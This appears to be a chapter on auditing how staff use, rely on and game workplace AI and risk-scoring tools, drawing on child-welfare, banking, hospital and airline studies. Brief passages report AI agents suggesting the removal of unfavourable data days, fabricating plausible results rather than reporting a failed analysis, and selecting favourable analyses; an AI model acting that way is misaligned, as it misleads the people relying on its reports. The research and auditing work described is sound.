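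**Mismatch between fields and notes.** Many operators fill in a structured form and also describe the case in their own words. If the form records no debts but the notes mention a car loan, the mismatch needs an explanation. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) for the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which child-protection caseworkers rate a family's risks from 0 to 5. They used data from an earlier project that covered 2,000 cases and turned the caseworkers' notes into numerical codes.

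Mismatches between the notes and the form were common. When the notes described an unsafe home, the caseworker had entered "no risk" for that item 31.5 percent of the time, and when they described economic hardship, 27 percent of the time. In the other direction, when the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves, the form showed at least moderate risk 45 percent of the time.

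Saxena and colleagues offer several innocent explanations for mismatches between the form and the notes, and they don't claim that caseworkers were gaming the form. A caseworker may write the notes later and remember different details, or the risk may change during the investigation. The two records can also cover different things. If somebody abused a child but the main caregiver has since made the child safe, the form may correctly show a high risk while the notes describe no continuing danger.

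A mismatch between the form and the notes is a reason to look at a case rather than evidence of gaming. It becomes more suspicious if the form nearly always differs in the operator's favor and the mismatches cluster near a threshold. Operators can defeat this test by writing notes that match the false entry.

### Scores that set foster parents' pay

Unlike these tests, fieldwork can show why people game a tool. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child-welfare services for the state. They observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

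Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) is a 104-item questionnaire that was originally meant to help people discuss a child's needs. The state later fed the answers into an algorithm that recommends mental health services, sets the level of foster care and calculates the foster parents' pay. Caseworkers complete the questionnaire every six months, using information from the foster parents. Foster parents are paid more when the child's needs are greater, so they benefit if the information they give makes the child's condition look worse.

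Staff described three reasons for inflating the scores. Good foster homes are scarce, and caseworkers want to keep a child from moving again. Many staff think the basic rate is too low. And some foster parents, who run foster care like a business, demand at least what they received for the previous child. One supervisor said that case managers "are being pressured into scoring children higher". New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the pay without attracting attention.

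Some of the altered scores were arguably more accurate than the ones the rules required. One child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up their job to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. This is still input gaming as defined here, because staff changed the entries to get a particular output, but an auditor who treated it like the bank officer's missing €13,000 would misunderstand it.

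Saxena and Guha use the word "gamification" but prefer "repair work", meaning extra effort to make a badly fitting system work for families. A program director rejected the charge of gaming outright, saying staff always have to interpret and bend policy. That defence fits the holiday case well but is weaker for the payments to foster parents who exaggerated for money. The inflated scores also led to some children getting therapy they didn't need.

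The agency's data specialists had seen cases where pay kept rising, although the state expected it to fall as children improved. Rising pay alone doesn't prove gaming, because some children get worse. A clinical therapist told the researchers that behaviour often deteriorates at first when a child starts therapy.

The fieldwork doesn't show how many scores were false. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021), an earlier study of the same child-welfare system, reported that the use of CANS to calculate pay came up in 73 percent of planning meetings and 85 percent of interviews. These figures show how much the subject occupied staff, but staff could discuss the payment formula without manipulating scores.

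### Rewording a prompt until the answer suits

With a language model, a new prompt is the equivalent of a new scoring attempt. An operator who dislikes the answer can rephrase the question, leave out an awkward fact or tell the model which conclusion they want.

The clearest workplace evidence comes from Meta. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (November 2026) described an AI agent that helps the company's staff analyse product experiments, which compare users who get a new version of a product with users who don't. Staff want their changes to work, and some asked questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another user noticed that removing one date would make the result statistically significant, and asked the agent to find a valid reason to remove it. Such prompts occasionally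 succeeded, and in some sessions the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days.

Searching like this makes false results likely. At the usual 5 percent significance level, someone who tests 20 independent measures of a change that has no effect has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result. An analyst might once have needed days to run that many comparisons, but the agent returns each one in seconds.

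Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or dates, and for exclusions that users add or experiments that they extend in response to the results. The test is whether the decision to launch a product rests on the measures and duration that staff chose beforehand. Meta doesn't treat every such search as gaming, since somebody investigating a fault has to check many measures and dates. Daley and colleagues don't report how often staff failed this test.

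Counting prompts would be a poor substitute for such an audit, because people often repeat and revise their requests for ordinary reasons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that 27 percent were further attempts at the same request with feedback, and another 5 percent were further attempts without it. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative assistant reformulated their requests 44.4 percent of the time, mostly to ask for changes such as a bluer image. A digital marketer interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) described modifying a response until it was "okay for me". That is ordinary editing in marketing, but a caseworker who did the same with a risk assessment could be manipulating the result.

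Comparing the content of the prompts is more useful. If a loan officer's second prompt adds that the applicant has repaid a debt, and the documents confirm it, the change is a correction. If the second prompt omits the debt or just asks for a more favourable assessment, the officer is probably gaming the tool. Prompts have an advantage over the bank's numerical entries because people sometimes state their purpose in a prompt. Once staff know about an audit, they may word their prompts more carefully.

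Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 invented claims, phrasing each question in nine ways. Small changes in wording, such as asking whether the claimant was "not covered", could reverse the answer. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to label texts for social science research. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result.

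These experiments show that the models tested were easy to game, but they don't show that anyone does this at work. In the second, even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses when researchers followed reasonable practice and weren't aiming for any particular result. A wrong answer from a reasonable-looking prompt is therefore weak evidence that someone meant to game the model.

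Running the same prompt on another model is a better test. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In 73.9 percent of cases for one task and 72.7 percent for the other, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next model released. An employer could rerun the final prompts from a sample of important decisions. About a quarter of the false results would recur on the second model, and some honest answers in borderline cases would change, so a different answer should lead to a review rather than an accusation.

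*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) found that a model's output changed when the researcher revealed what the result was for. An operator who mentions the conclusion they need in the first prompt may therefore get it without retrying, in which case the log will show a single attempt.

Prompts that push for a particular result don't always make models less accurate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two coding agents with prompts that encouraged them to confirm a published result. Their overall accuracy stayed the same or improved, and one agent's rose from 93.4 to 94.1 percent. But when an analysis couldn't be completed, the same encouragement led both agents to make up plausible results instead of reporting the problem. An audit should therefore include cases where the correct answer was that there wasn't enough information.

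If the tool is an agent that chooses its own analysis, the employer can also rerun it on random subsets of the data, as in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), to estimate how much more likely it is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable. In that study, leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100 percent of their analyses in another, so an employer can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one task will behave well on another.

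All these checks need the prompts the operator tried. If someone experiments with wordings in a private chatbot and pastes only the successful one into the employer's tool, the tool's record will contain only the last attempt, as the records in the bank's official systems did.

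## Outages, faults and planted cases as tests of reliance

A record of a single case cannot show how much an operator relied on an AI tool, because it does not include the decision they would have made with a different output or none. Researchers can instead compare two groups of cases that are alike except that operators saw the output in only one of them. Any difference in decisions beyond what chance would produce is then the effect of seeing the output.

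The main difficulty is finding groups that are alike. The simplest approach compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, but other things change over the same period. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince that found a 20 percent fall in the rate at which staff opened cases after discretionary reports once the county had its risk score. The rate fell by a similar proportion for reports of abuse, which staff must investigate whatever the score, so something other than the score could explain the whole decline.

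### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault can create an unplanned test of reliance. After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros for families that had records, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports on which staff had discretion. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

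What is now the high-risk default was then a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, which should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory flag that should not have appeared | 57% |

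Staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, mainly when the score was too low. When it was too high, they investigated less often only in the top range. They seem to have chosen well, because among the families visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons. The fault didn't affect the phone call or the records that screeners could look up themselves, and these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. The county takes the result as a sign that staff treat the score as useful information without relying on it too much.

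However, screeners who never looked at the score would produce much the same table, because families whose correct score is higher tend to have more worrying records and would be investigated more often anyway. A better test of reliance is to take reports with the same correct score and see whether decisions vary with the displayed score. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

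This suggests the displayed score made little difference to those reports. Yet staff investigated 58 percent of such reports before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards, with no apparent change in policy or incoming calls. It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two findings, though having the tool may have made screeners look harder at family histories in general.

The comparison also has a flaw. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because information about the family had changed, for example when staff had since identified a different perpetrator. If investigations uncovered such information, they could have raised the recalculated scores of families that staff had already decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores much less than the fault did.

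De-Arteaga and colleagues did find slight automation bias in a later version of the study, which used regression analysis. Automation bias means following a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. The bias appeared in reports that needed a supervisor's approval to screen out, so screeners may have followed the tool to avoid that step rather than because they believed the score. The researchers still conclude that staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

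They also cite Bushway and colleagues' study of judges in Maryland, where human error had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An employer studying a fault should therefore analyse errors in each direction separately, since an average could hide the effect.

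The screeners' previous experience may matter a lot. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), also about child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than senior workers' decisions did. The senior workers had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Workers can match the score without relying on it, and the two groups may have handled different reports. But if newer staff do rely on the score more, the reassuring result from 2016 and 2017 will become less relevant as experienced screeners leave.

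### Scores that were available only some of the time

An outage lets an employer compare cases handled with the AI tool's output to cases handled without it. The employer should compare cases from similar times of day, because systems may fail more often when the office is busy.

An operator who knows that a score is missing may act differently from one who has never had a score, either by examining the records more carefully or by guessing what the score would have been. In Douglas County, the software didn't calculate scores for some reports that arrived after 5 pm, and Eiermann and colleagues found that teams still speculated about what those scores would have been.

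The morning-only score that Haim and Vaithianathan studied left a longer-lasting gap. The tool went live in December 2021. The data include roughly 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, but the main regressions on screening decisions use only 6,845 of them.

The researchers describe their design as difference-in-differences, which would subtract any gap between morning and afternoon decisions that existed before the tool. But they acknowledge that they couldn't carry out this analysis, because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating the morning and afternoon sessions before the launch. This is a serious weakness, because the sessions weren't equivalent. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. The regressions point the other way, towards slightly fewer investigations with the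 tool.

In the regression with the most controls, staff with the tool investigated low-risk and medium-risk reports about 9 percentage points less often. The estimated reductions were about 4 points for high-risk reports and 2 points for very high-risk reports. The differences between these categories are only just distinguishable from chance, so the study is better evidence that the effect was small than of which risk categories it occurred in.

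The effects faded after the early months, while recorded use of the tool increased. An employer who saw only the usage figures would have thought the tool was becoming more influential. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have begun to disregard the score, or may have already learned what they could from it. The score may also have become less accurate.

The comparison would understate the tool's influence if staff had learned from its scores. Workers signed up for sessions around their own schedules, so someone who saw scores one morning could later sit on an afternoon team. If they had learned which family histories produce high scores, they could apply that knowledge without seeing a score. Morning and afternoon decisions would then become more alike, even though the tool had influenced both.

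The same study also used a method that works when the score is available. The display changed colour as predicted risk passed certain thresholds, so two reports with almost the same risk could have different colours. A jump in investigations at a threshold is therefore probably due to the display. The study found no effect at most thresholds, but reports just inside the red "very high" category led to more investigations than those just below it. Investigations fell at the threshold between "very low" and "low", which is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

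Any employer whose tool has a threshold can try this method without withholding anything from anyone. It measures the label's effect only on cases near the threshold, and it fails if operators alter inputs to move cases across the threshold, as the bank's loan officers did.

### Showing the score at random

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, Douglas County introduced its score in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial. The filmed meetings came from that trial.

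Eiermann and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the trial, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), describe its effects as modest. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. According to the Allegheny department's review, the score also reduced the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, or a little over half a minute in meetings that averaged 12 minutes a report.

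Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out that the Douglas County trial could not detect effects on what later happened to the children, because of disruption from the pandemic and the way the county randomised. The county randomised teams, so a family without a score on its first report could have one on its next. This matters little when measuring how a score affects one decision, but over time it mixes the two groups of families.

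Their own trial, in another Colorado county, assigned each household to a group once and kept it there if someone reported it again. It covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Staff looked up every family in the same software, which displayed scores for only one group. Where scores were available, staff wrote them in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

Access to the score didn't increase the number of investigations. Staff investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and this changed little when they could see the scores. An employer who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that nobody relied on the tool.

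But in hospital records, children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer later admissions for injuries. In that group, staff had investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. If so, the tool changed which families staff investigated without making them follow its scores.

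The evidence for this benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. A difference in injuries at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the score had no effect. For an index combining six kinds of hospital visit, the figure was just under 5 percent, but the researchers hadn't specified that index in advance.

The study also used an outage as a check. For 11 percent of the children whose scores should have been visible, staff tried to look up the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children's outcomes resembled those of the group without scores, as they should if seeing the score made the difference. But this group probably had only about 250 children, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

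Operators elsewhere have followed a score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Similar tools can evidently affect decisions quite differently, so an employer can't assume that another office's results apply to its own.

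### What a small effect can hide

Suppose a tool advises investigation in 1,000 cases, and the software shows this advice in a random half of them. Staff investigate 310 of the 500 cases in which they see the advice and 300 of the 500 in which they don't. The rates are 62 and 60 percent, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.031,

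or 3.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8. The advice may have made no difference, prompted a moderate number of investigations or put staff off investigating. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, the employer would need roughly 9,300 cases in each group.

More cases would make the average more precise, but opposite reactions can still cancel out. In 500 cases, the advice might persuade staff to investigate 40 that they would otherwise have dismissed. It might also lead them to dismiss 30 that they would otherwise have investigated, perhaps because it prompts them to look up the family's history and they find a colleague has already dealt with the problem. The net effect is 10 extra investigations, or 2 percent of cases, although the advice changed 70 decisions, or 14 percent.

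The totals are compatible with almost any amount of influence. Ignoring sampling error, the advice must have changed at least 2 percent of decisions. It could have changed as many as 78 percent, if it switched 40 percent of all cases from dismissal to investigation and 38 percent from investigation to dismissal. Nobody would expect an effect that large in a workplace, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

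Splitting the results by type of operator can reveal some of this. Suppose new and experienced staff each handled half of the cases:

| | Investigated with advice | Investigated without advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | 165 of 250 (66%) | 140 of 250 (56%) | +10 points |
| Experienced staff | 145 of 250 (58%) | 160 of 250 (64%) | −6 points |
| All staff | 310 of 500 (62%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | +2 points |

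The interval for new staff runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the advice probably influenced them. For experienced staff it runs from about −15 to +3, which is compatible with no effect. The employer should choose such groups before seeing the results, to guard against chance findings. Asking for a first judgement in some cases would also show which way individual decisions moved.

Even if the advice changed no decisions, the trial wouldn't show why. Most of the Pennsylvania judges ignored their risk tool, while the Douglas County teams usually discussed the score and then kept their original decision. Either behaviour would produce an effect near zero. A clearer display might help people who never notice the output, but it would do little for a team that has read the score and thinks it gives too much weight to the past. To tell the two behaviours apart, the employer also needs to observe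 or interview staff, or at least log whether they opened the output.

Favourable opinions and continued use don't establish whether operators rely on a tool. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* reports a randomised trial of an alert that staff described as valuable and unobtrusive, and that departments were still using six months later. The alert had no detectable effect on how soon patients got antibiotics (hazard ratio 0.85, 95 percent interval 0.63 to 1.16, where a ratio above 1 would mean faster treatment). It could still have produced a modest improvement. Clinicians may already have recognised most of the patients the alert identified.

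### Planted cases

Airport security routinely tests screeners with planted cases. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the object, a message explains that it was fictitious. If the screener misses it, a message explains that a planted object was missed. The hit rate is the share of planted objects that a screener finds.

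In ordinary work, nobody knows how many threats screeners miss. Planted images let the employer count misses because it knows which images contain threats. The hit rate needs to be considered alongside the false alarm rate, since a screener who flagged every bag would find every planted object. Judging one screener also takes a fair number of images. If a screener finds 80 of 100 planted threats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate is about 72 to 88 percent.

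Screeners could learn to recognise the images. If software draws ten images at random each shift from a library of 1,000, a screener will have seen about 63 percent of the library after 100 shifts. An inserted object may also look slightly unnatural, for instance if it doesn't fit among the things around it. A high hit rate could then reflect familiarity with the test rather than skill at finding threats. The employer can check for this by regularly adding new images. If a screener finds 90 percent of repeated images but 70 percent of new ones, the 70 percent figure is the better guide to performance on real bags.

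Threat projection measures how well people detect threats, but a hit rate alone doesn't show whether they relied on an AI tool. To measure reliance, the employer has to vary the tool's output on the same planted case. Suppose a bank disguises an old loan application and sends it to 200 officers. A random half see a score of 70, and the rest see 30. If 45 of the 100 officers shown the high score approve the loan, compared with 25 of the 100 shown the low score, the higher score raised the approval rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 33. Because the application is identical, differences between cases can't explain the result.

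The bank can also compare each decision with what a careful assessment would recommend, to find out whether officers notice a bad score. Observation or logging might also reveal officers' informal checks. However, the application has to pass as real. An officer who looks up the applicant in another system and finds nothing will become suspicious, and colleagues who discuss their cases may notice they have the same one. If the bank plants wrong scores too often, officers may learn to distrust a tool that is usually right.

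### Withholding or falsifying output in live work

Hiding a tool's output from some operators is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the tool helps. The group without it then gets the service it would have had anyway, and the trial may show whether to give the tool to everyone. If Grimon and Mills are right, some children in the group without scores suffered injuries that a score might have prevented. But the researchers could not have known this beforehand, and the county made the tool available for all children when the trial ended.

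Once there is good evidence that a tool prevents harm, withholding it just to measure reliance is much harder to defend. An employer could instead use outages and thresholds, or introduce a new version at different times in different offices. It should also get advice from people with no stake in the tool. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) reports that the county's project took account of ethicists' recommendations for a similar tool in Pennsylvania and had an independent evaluation.

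Deliberately showing wrong output on real cases can harm the people involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of the errors they studied would not have been ethically feasible. Families would have had no say in the trial, yet a false low score could lead a screener to leave a child in danger, and a false high score could send an investigator to a family's home without good reason.

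Planted cases and simulations avoid this but are less realistic, since people may decide differently when they know that no child is at risk. The employer must also stop a planted case before it affects anyone. The software should reveal that a threat is fictitious before the screener finishes with the passenger's bag, and a bank should intercept a planted application before an officer asks a credit agency about it. In child protection, a planted report takes up time that a real family may need, and an investigator should never set out because of one.

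In a fair arrangement, operators would know in advance that some cases will be planted, but not which ones, and would have a promise that the results will not be used to discipline them. An employer that secretly planted applications just below the approval threshold to catch officers altering inputs would be running a disciplinary investigation.

Accidental faults raise fewer of these problems, provided the employer corrects them as soon as it finds them rather than leaving them in place to collect more data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common but that organisations rarely disclose them. Employers could learn more from them if they recorded every wrong output that staff saw and let outside researchers study the records.

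## How being watched changes what is seen

Reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by being observed, is hard to measure because an observer can't record what people do when nobody is there. Measuring it takes a second record that runs all the time. Some hospitals have such a record for hand hygiene, from sensors in their soap and hand-rub dispensers, and much of the best evidence comes from them. Hand-hygiene researchers usually call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after early industrial experiments whose interpretation is still disputed.

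### Hand hygiene with and without an auditor

Hospital auditors watch staff to see whether they clean their hands when they should. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used a tracking system to record the auditors' movements and every use of the hand hygiene dispensers in two hospital units for eight months.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
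|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| In sight, but 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| In sight, but in the week before | 1.07 |

The increase came after the auditors arrived, so it wasn't a result of them choosing busy places to stand. It occurred only in hallways where staff could see an auditor, with no significant change inside patient rooms.

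Dispenser records don't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands, so *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) combined them with an observer's notes in a German intensive care unit. Over ten morning sessions, staff cleaned their hands on 70 percent of the occasions that called for it. The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during those sessions and 2.6 in the same rooms on days without an observer. The researchers call this a 24 percent drop and put the true compliance rate at about 53 percent. But going from 3.9 to 2.6 is a drop of a third, which would put compliance nearer 47 percent. Both estimates assume that patients needed the same amount of care on days with and without an observer.

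The observer in that study was a student. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80 to 85 percent in the same unit over the years, so staff may react more strongly to someone with authority. The amount of sanitiser staff took each time hardly changed. Rahe and colleagues think people choose the amount almost unconsciously. If so, an observer mainly affects what people decide to do, not how they habitually do it.

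Reactivity has no standard correction. Purssell, Chudleigh and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies, mostly of poor quality, and found effects from 4.2 to 65.3 percent, with a median of 35.6 percent. An employer would therefore have to measure the effect in its own offices.

An employer could measure how an observer affects loan officers' work by using the AI tool's interaction log. The log might show that officers open the score panel for 90 percent of applications when an observer sits beside them and 60 percent on similar days without one. It might also show that they rerun the tool on 5 percent of applications with the observer there and 12 percent without. The observer's notes would then overstate how often officers usually open the panel and understate how often they rerun the tool by more than half. Conversations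 with colleagues leave no log entry, so the employer can't measure how the observer affects those.

### Whether airline crews behave normally

Airline observation audits (LOSA) rely on non-jeopardy to keep pilots from performing for the observer, and several things suggest that it works at least partly. Observers record errors on most flights, and they have watched many crews skip cross-checks that a crew trying to impress them would have done. Klinect and colleagues report that crews rarely refuse an observer, and that pilots resist later audits less once they have seen the results of the first and what management plans to do about them.

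The FAA argues that people naturally "work to the rules" in front of an auditor but soon return to normal when the observer is a colleague. This seems plausible, but the FAA offers no data to support it.

Errors on observed flights don't show that crews behave as usual in front of an observer. If crews deliberately omitted a checklist item on 10 percent of observed flights and 30 percent of unobserved ones, an audit would still find many omissions. Audits probably understate intentional non-compliance, which includes most workarounds, more than mistakes, because pilots can choose to follow a rule they normally ignore but can't suppress a slip they don't notice. The low refusal rate is also ambiguous, since a crew may agree to be observed because refusing would look suspicious.

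Airlines could test this better than most employers, because aircraft record their own flight path. An airline could compare the share of unstable approaches on audited flights with the share on all flights by the same aircraft type in the same months. The comparison doesn't need flight numbers, which observers leave off their forms. Klinect and colleagues offer no such check. Even a good match would not show whether pilots cross-check their computer entries when no observer is present.

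### What operators would hide, and for how long

Input gaming is the workaround operators are most likely to hide, because it is deliberate, can amount to falsifying an official record, and is easy to put off until the observer has left. The Wisconsin caseworkers who inflated foster-care scores took care to avoid attention.

Silent non-use takes less effort to conceal, because an operator only has to open the output and look at it for a few seconds. Informal checks are the least embarrassing of the three. Asking a colleague looks conscientious, so operators may do it more often in front of an observer, unless they aren't supposed to discuss cases. This ranking is based on operators' motives, because the hand-hygiene studies measured only one behaviour, which everybody agrees is right.

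Some studies suggest that people get used to an observer. Leonard and Masatu (2006, *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*) interviewed patients in Tanzania who had seen a clinician before or after the research team arrived. The quality of care they described was steady beforehand, rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, and then fell, beginning to resemble its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations.

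For *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients*, Goodwin, Stange and colleagues (2017) observed 138 family doctors in Ohio on two days about four months apart. Consultations were a minute, or 10 percent, longer on the first day. The effect seems small, but the researchers had tried to minimise it, for instance by not telling doctors their hypotheses. The observers were poor judges of their own influence. They thought they had affected about 17 percent of the doctors, but 45 percent of the doctors who answered said the observer had changed what they did at least slightly.

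Hand-hygiene studies show less evidence that people get used to an observer. The review *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* reports one estimate that staff changed their behaviour 14 minutes after an observer appeared, and changed it further after 50 minutes. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found about 2.5 times as many dispenser uses in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

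One likely reason for the difference is effort. A doctor has to work harder to give every patient a more thorough consultation, while pressing a dispenser takes a second. If so, a long stay won't stop operators from opening a score for the observer's benefit, because they can keep that up indefinitely. A long stay is more likely to reveal gaming that saves time or earns money. A loan officer on commission can't afford to let every borderline application fail for three months, though they could hold those applications until the observer is away.

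Observers can also hide what they are looking for. Hospital nurses often scan barcodes to match a drug to a patient, and some work around the scanner. In the protocol *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, observers join nurses' drug rounds in the Netherlands and say they are monitoring how the ward distributes medication. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which also used disguised observation, asks whether researchers have the right to observe people who don't fully know what the observers are recording. The hospitals' directors and ward managers knew about that study, but this does not replace the nurses' consent.

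Disguising an observation probably reduces reactivity. But an employer that promises non-jeopardy while giving operators a false reason for the visit can expect them to doubt the promise too. Purssell and colleagues note that the World Health Organization advises against covert hand-hygiene audits partly because staff who find out may become mistrustful and resentful.

### When the observer is a log

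The sensors in the German hospital made a good baseline partly because staff had six months to get used to them and the records identified nobody. Most workplace software records the user's name, so its logging can also change how people behave.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran an experiment with 450 freelancers hired to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An evaluator's opinion would help decide who got a better-paid second job. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the recommendation.

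Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator couldn't see them do so and 26.2 percent when the evaluator could, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They had little to gain by appearing independent, because they knew the evaluator had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI. But their fear of appearing dependent on the AI had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

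This is a more serious problem than an operator pretending to look at a score, because the monitoring changed the decisions themselves. Whether people rely on the AI more or less when watched depends on what they think the watcher wants. The workers in Almog's study relied on it less, whereas some Allegheny County staff who felt watched said they had relied on the score more.

### Use counts as targets

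The clearest evidence of what happens when managers count AI use comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied an internal AI assistant at a Chinese medical-device company. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025, but only 14.8 percent tried it that month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2 percent of monthly pay for repeated failures.

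By the end of June, 59.1 percent of employees had used the assistant. But among employees who submitted any queries in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200, and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Queries surged in the last days of the month. A language model classified the text of each query, and 31 percent were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

Padding like this makes silent non-use harder to find, since someone who never uses the assistant for a decision can still have a perfect record. It isn't input gaming in the sense used here, because the employees didn't care what the assistant answered. The 31 percent is an uncertain measure of padding, because some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, and some sensible-looking work questions may have been asked only to fill the quota.

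In July the company lowered the target to 100 after complaints that 200 took too much time. Some branches switched at once, some later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees on the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average by about 29 queries per employee, 26 of them repeated or off-task. The estimated fall in other queries was about 3, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 12 to a rise of 6.

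Sales per salesperson rose by about 7 percent. That estimate comes from only eight branches, and the data can't show whether staff sold more because they wasted less time on queries. Some staff also padded their query counts to meet the new target, with 11 percent of active employees submitting exactly 100 queries.

Technology companies had similar trouble with counts of tokens, the units of text that language models process and providers charge for. Amazon staff reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company scrapped in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Meta also had a leaderboard. By June it was building a system to track each employee's use in real time and cap their spending, according to an internal memo seen by The Information and cited by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026, *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错*).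 Uber and AT&T also introduced caps (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*).

In September, Meta told engineers it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company called this a clarification of what it had always done, and that some employees disagreed.

Amazon's October guidelines for engineers call token counts "deeply flawed" but keep them because, they say, the counts correlate well with useful output. That correlation could weaken as more people learn that managers look at the count. The guidelines also tell engineers that if AI doesn't help their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and ask them to write down why. This is a good way for managers to learn from non-use that would otherwise go unexplained. But managers are also supposed to find out why the lightest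 users on their team use AI so little, so some engineers may still prefer to inflate their token counts.

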